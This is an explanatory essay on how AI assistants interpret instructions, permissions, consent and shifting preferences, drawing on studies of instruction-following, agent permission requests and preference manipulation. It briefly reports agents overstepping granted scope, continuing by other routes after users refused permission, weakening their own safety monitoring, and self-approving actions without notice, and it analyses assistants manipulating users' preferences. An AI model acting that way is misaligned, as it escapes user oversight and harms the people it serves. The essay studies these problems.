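In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) argue that a helpful speaker chooses between instructions and descriptions by considering how many decisions the listener will make alone. An instruction names an action, while a description gives information about what makes an option good or bad. If Leila's assistant shows her every train before buying a ticket, she only has to give an instruction, such as "take the 9:40". If it will be buying tickets without her for a month, a description will help it more, such as that she would rather arrive the evening before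 than get up at five.

In their model, a guide sends one message to a tourist who is picking mushrooms. Each colour and pattern is worth a fixed number of points, such as +1 for spots or −2 for blue, and each patch of ground offers three mushrooms. "Pick the spotted red one" settles the choice in the patch in front of the tourist. In a later patch without that mushroom, a tourist who takes words literally picks at random. "Spots are worth +1" may not settle today's choice, but it helps wherever there are spots. If the tourist will visit H patches, the average value of a message is

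value = (1/H) × points in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected points in a future patch

Suppose the instruction "take the 9:40" gains Leila 10 points on this trip and nothing on later ones, while the description gains her 6 points on this trip and 4 on each later one. The instruction is better for a single trip. Over two trips they tie at 10 points, and over four the description gains 18 points to the instruction's 10.

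People do adapt in this way. In the experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from a menu of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see and zero, one or three patches that nobody could see. Of the participants, 96 used both kinds of message, favouring instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for the rest.

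Sumers and colleagues then compared programs that interpreted the 2,772 messages. One that took them literally would earn an average of 0.79 points in a future patch, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. Another modeled why a guide would send each message and used this to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. It would earn 0.94, slightly more than a version given the true number of patches (0.93), because people didn't follow the model exactly. Two versions that assumed a fixed number of patches would earn 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the improvement came from interpreting instructions better.

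The messages also helped programs that then learned by trial and error. After 25 choices, a program without a message had lost 12.14 points compared with perfect play. The loss fell to 10.23 points when the program took the message literally and to 9.55 when it inferred the guide's horizon. The task was much simpler than a household, since guides picked one message from a menu and everyone knew what each message meant. Still, the result gives an assistant good reason to consider how closely Leila was supervising it when she spoke.

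Suppose a traveler gives her AI assistant an instruction 80% of the time when she is thinking only about this trip, and 30% of the time when she is also thinking about later trips. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, then after she says "take the 9:40," there is a 73% chance that she was thinking only about this trip. The assistant shouldn't conclude from the instruction that she likes mid-morning trains.

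What Leila leaves out of her instructions also depends on how closely she supervises the assistant. While she can veto each ticket, she doesn't need to mention that she hates overnight coaches. Before the assistant starts booking alone, it should therefore ask what else she would want it to know, because in months of checking every booking she may never have mentioned the things she would have vetoed.

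### Preference, permission and consent

An assistant can also apply an instruction to a situation the speaker didn't have in mind. For example, suppose Leila says "no messages, please" before a dentist's appointment, and two weeks later the assistant doesn't tell her about a cancelled flight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

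A "yes" from Leila might express a preference, a standing permission, or consent to a specific act. A preference for an option doesn't authorise the assistant to pay for it. A standing permission, like the one to rebook cancelled trains, covers future cases that meet its conditions. Consent to a specific act covers that act as the assistant described it, at the stated price, and ends once the assistant has carried it out.

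A person can consent to something once without preferring it or giving standing permission for it. Leila may consent to a week by the sea because Tomas wants it, although she prefers the mountains. The assistant would be treating her consent as standing permission if it booked the same hotel next summer because she agreed this time, or as a preference if it started recommending beaches.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents. One interviewee had given an agent permission to use a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. After another interviewee refused several permission requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

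A refusal can therefore mean "not this way" or "don't do this at all", and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users say which they mean. If Leila won't let the assistant phone Nora's school, an email might be a sensible alternative, but it would go against Leila's wishes if she wanted Nora to speak to her teacher herself.

Users may also misunderstand which kind of authority they have given. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the "Needs approval" setting on, Claude sometimes let a language model approve an action without notifying the user. In one case, Claude created an email draft this way. A draft does little harm, but a user who believes she is approving each action has unknowingly given a standing permission.

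### Approvals that carry little information

The best recent data on approvals come from programmers, whose agents may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a more informative test, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result.

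If Leila catches as few unwanted bookings as she would errors in a summary she hasn't checked, her approval tells the assistant almost nothing about what she wants.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem much less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not clearly lower than the 67% among the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy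 users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

Uninformative approval requests make matters worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. "Complete checkout?" also leaves out the consequences. Leila could judge "Pay €212, non-refundable, and give the hotel your phone number" much better.

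A user who approves most requests may not want an assistant to ask less often. *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, inferred from a simulated user's 95% approval rate that she wanted fewer interruptions. It then skipped a check on low-risk plans but still stopped for hazards such as security-sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues object to treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve when they are tired or facing a deadline. A third of the people who answered their questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

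Both readings can be partly right. Leila may want fewer questions and still not want the things she approved without reading. The assistant could ask her whether it interrupts too often, and then ask fewer questions by limiting itself to refundable bookings, which gives it less power instead of more.

Having people write rules in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote blocked less overreach than review of each action by either a person or a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved most of the overreach.

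*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking whether people read an agent's proposals by measuring how long they take to approve them and how often they edit or reject them. It also suggests planting serious errors in some proposals and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If Leila approves a €400 booking within a second, she probably hasn't read it, so the assistant shouldn't count her approval as evidence about her taste in hotels.

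Corrections are more informative than approvals. If Leila says "Not that airport again", her assistant probably learns more than it would from twenty approvals. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real sessions with coding agents and found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by correcting what it had done. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), compared with 34% for a risky command.

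### When the agent changes the preference

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to disobey either her earlier instruction or her current one.

The assistant may also have caused the change. If its training rewards it for Alice's future satisfaction, it could learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up sincerely content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

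Standard reinforcement learning can't express this problem, because its reward function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a variable for the person's state of mind, which determines how she scores each action. The agent's actions can change that state as well as the world. The same meal can then get a low score from the earlier Alice and a high one from the later Alice, so a designer has to choose whose score the agent should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

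| Whose judgment the agent serves | Objection |
|---|---|
| Alice when she gave the instruction | It can lock her into old wishes, or push her towards a goal she will hate once she reaches it |
| Alice at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Alice at the end, looking back | Any influence counts as a success if she ends up approving |
| Alice as she would have become without the agent | The agent can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
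| Alice at each moment, but with a ban on changing how her wishes develop | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Alice's immediate reaction only | Some manipulation works at once, as clickbait does, and the agent can't plan ahead |
| Alice on reflection, or another version of her that someone considers the right one | Somebody has to decide which version is right, and serving it can still change her into someone else |
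| Every possible Alice, none of whom may be worse off than with no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Requiring every version of Alice to benefit is the safest answer, but if her two selves disagree strongly enough, the assistant could neither order the burger nor refuse to. Following her reflective self is more appealing, since most people can think of a wish they would drop after a good night's sleep. But an assistant that predicts what Alice would want on reflection can easily overrule her with its own opinion.

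Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Leila's assistant could talk her out of caring about privacy. That would annoy her at first, which lowers her satisfaction by 5 points, but she would be 2 points more satisfied with every later booking because she would now accept the cheap sites. An assistant that looks one booking ahead has no reason to try, but over three bookings the 6-point gain outweighs the 5-point loss. A short horizon is also risky, because the agent may ignore long-term harm from tricks that work immediately.

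Carroll and colleagues use toy examples and assume that the designer knows every reward function the person might have and how each one arises. Their analysis shows what different objectives would reward, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants change people. They cite flattery by language models and clickbait in recommendations as documented cases that fit the analysis. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing AI's influence on how preferences form. Someone would still have to decide which influence is acceptable.

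Leila's assistant could mistake its own influence for a real change of mind. Suppose it remarks for three months that every company leaks data anyway, and she stops caring about privacy. Her choices about hotels, shops and cameras will all change together and stay changed, just as they would if she had changed her mind on her own. The assistant can suspect that it influenced her only if it has kept a record of what it told her.

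The agent could also ask Leila beforehand which kinds of influence she welcomes. She might want reminders about what the family spends on takeaways, but no arguments for sharing more data. When Alice gives her instruction, she could say what should be enough to undo it, such as a second request the next morning. She may later resent the delay, but it postpones only one meal, and she chose the rule herself.

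### When norms and values change each other

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant aiming only to satisfy Leila's current preferences can also miss changes in the people around her. Ajmeri and colleagues describe two processes by which norms and values affect each other. In value reflection, a person reconsiders how much something matters to her, or realises for the first time that it does. In norm revision, an organisation changes its norms.

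Norms and values can each lead the other to change. When people no longer trust an organisation to protect something they care about, such as security, they may stop following its norms until it revises them. People who quickly adopt a new norm may also come to care about what it protects. For example, Leila might start to value free evenings only after a norm at her office gives her some.

Assistants could speed up both processes. If most of Leila's colleagues get assistants that hold messages until the morning, a message sent at ten at night no longer disturbs them, and the norm against sending one loses its purpose. But assistants also make replies easier to write, so clients may start to expect them within the hour. Her own assistant would be learning the office's norms largely by watching other assistants. The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation came to share so many silly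 norms by learning from each other in this way.

Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that an agent start value reflection when it repeatedly fails to find a way of acting that satisfies both its principal's values and the norms well enough. The agent would then re-examine the order and strength of its principal's values, asking her when necessary. A persistent mismatch could also prompt the organisation to revise a norm. The organisation would identify the norm responsible, generate possible changes to its conditions, penalties or priority, and choose among them, taking account of members' different values.

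For instance, if Leila's assistant found five times in a month that it couldn't both answer a client the same day and leave Piet alone in the evening, it could ask her which matters more to her now. She can't change the office norm by herself, but she could take the five cases to her team.

Ajmeri and colleagues think an organisation needs to adapt its norms to its members' preferences, and its members need to reconsider their values. An organisation that keeps adjusting its norms may end up following passing demands, while members who never reconsider their values may force it to adopt ever more rigid or complicated norms. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but people can't coordinate if norms or values change too fast.

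Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no experiment. They note that nobody has formalised how large or lasting a mismatch has to be before it should trigger a response, so the threshold of five times in a month is a guess.

### Keeping the record current

Since words, permissions and wishes all go out of date, the assistant needs to know how old each entry in its record is and how far it reaches. Of the respondents Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 57.9% wanted a lasting log of what their agents had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could do. Leila's record might include these entries:

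| Entry | Kind | When it ends | What the assistant does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather arrive the evening before" | Preference | No fixed date, but due for review after a year or a change of job | Treats it as a guess and checks it |
| "Rebook cancelled trains for up to €50 extra" | Standing permission | 30 June | Asks each time |
| "Yes, book that room for €112" | Consent | When it has booked the room, or if the price or terms change | Asks again for any other booking |
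| "Only airlines may have my passport scan" | Hard limit | When Leila withdraws it | Asks before sending the scan to anyone new |

No source tests a complete procedure for maintaining such a record, but the evidence above suggests the following steps:

1. **Date each entry.** The assistant stores Leila's own words with the date, the situation and how closely she was supervising it. It marks whether she volunteered the statement, agreed to a suggestion or never said it at all, and notes what it had recently told her about the subject.
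2. **Limit it.** The entry states which tasks, people and amounts it covers, and when it ends. If the assistant isn't sure how far a permission reaches, it uses the narrower reading until a new case gives it a reason to ask. When a permission expires, the assistant loses freedom. A ban shouldn't expire merely because it is old.
3. **Review it when something changes.** A new job, a refused booking or a run of corrections is a better reason for a review than the calendar, though permissions that involve money also need a regular date. The assistant asks what has changed before it shows Leila the old entry, so that she doesn't simply approve it. It shows her only a few entries at a time.
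4. **Make withdrawal easy.** Leila can cancel an entry without giving a reason. The assistant then stops any pending action that depends on it and tells her what it can no longer undo. It also recalculates whatever it inferred from the entry, because otherwise a weight it learned from a deleted purchase would go on steering new ones.

Some of Leila's authority ends on its own. If she has allowed the assistant to share Nora's location with the school, the assistant should stop sharing it when Nora turns eighteen, even if the entry gives a later date, and ask Nora whether she wants it to continue.
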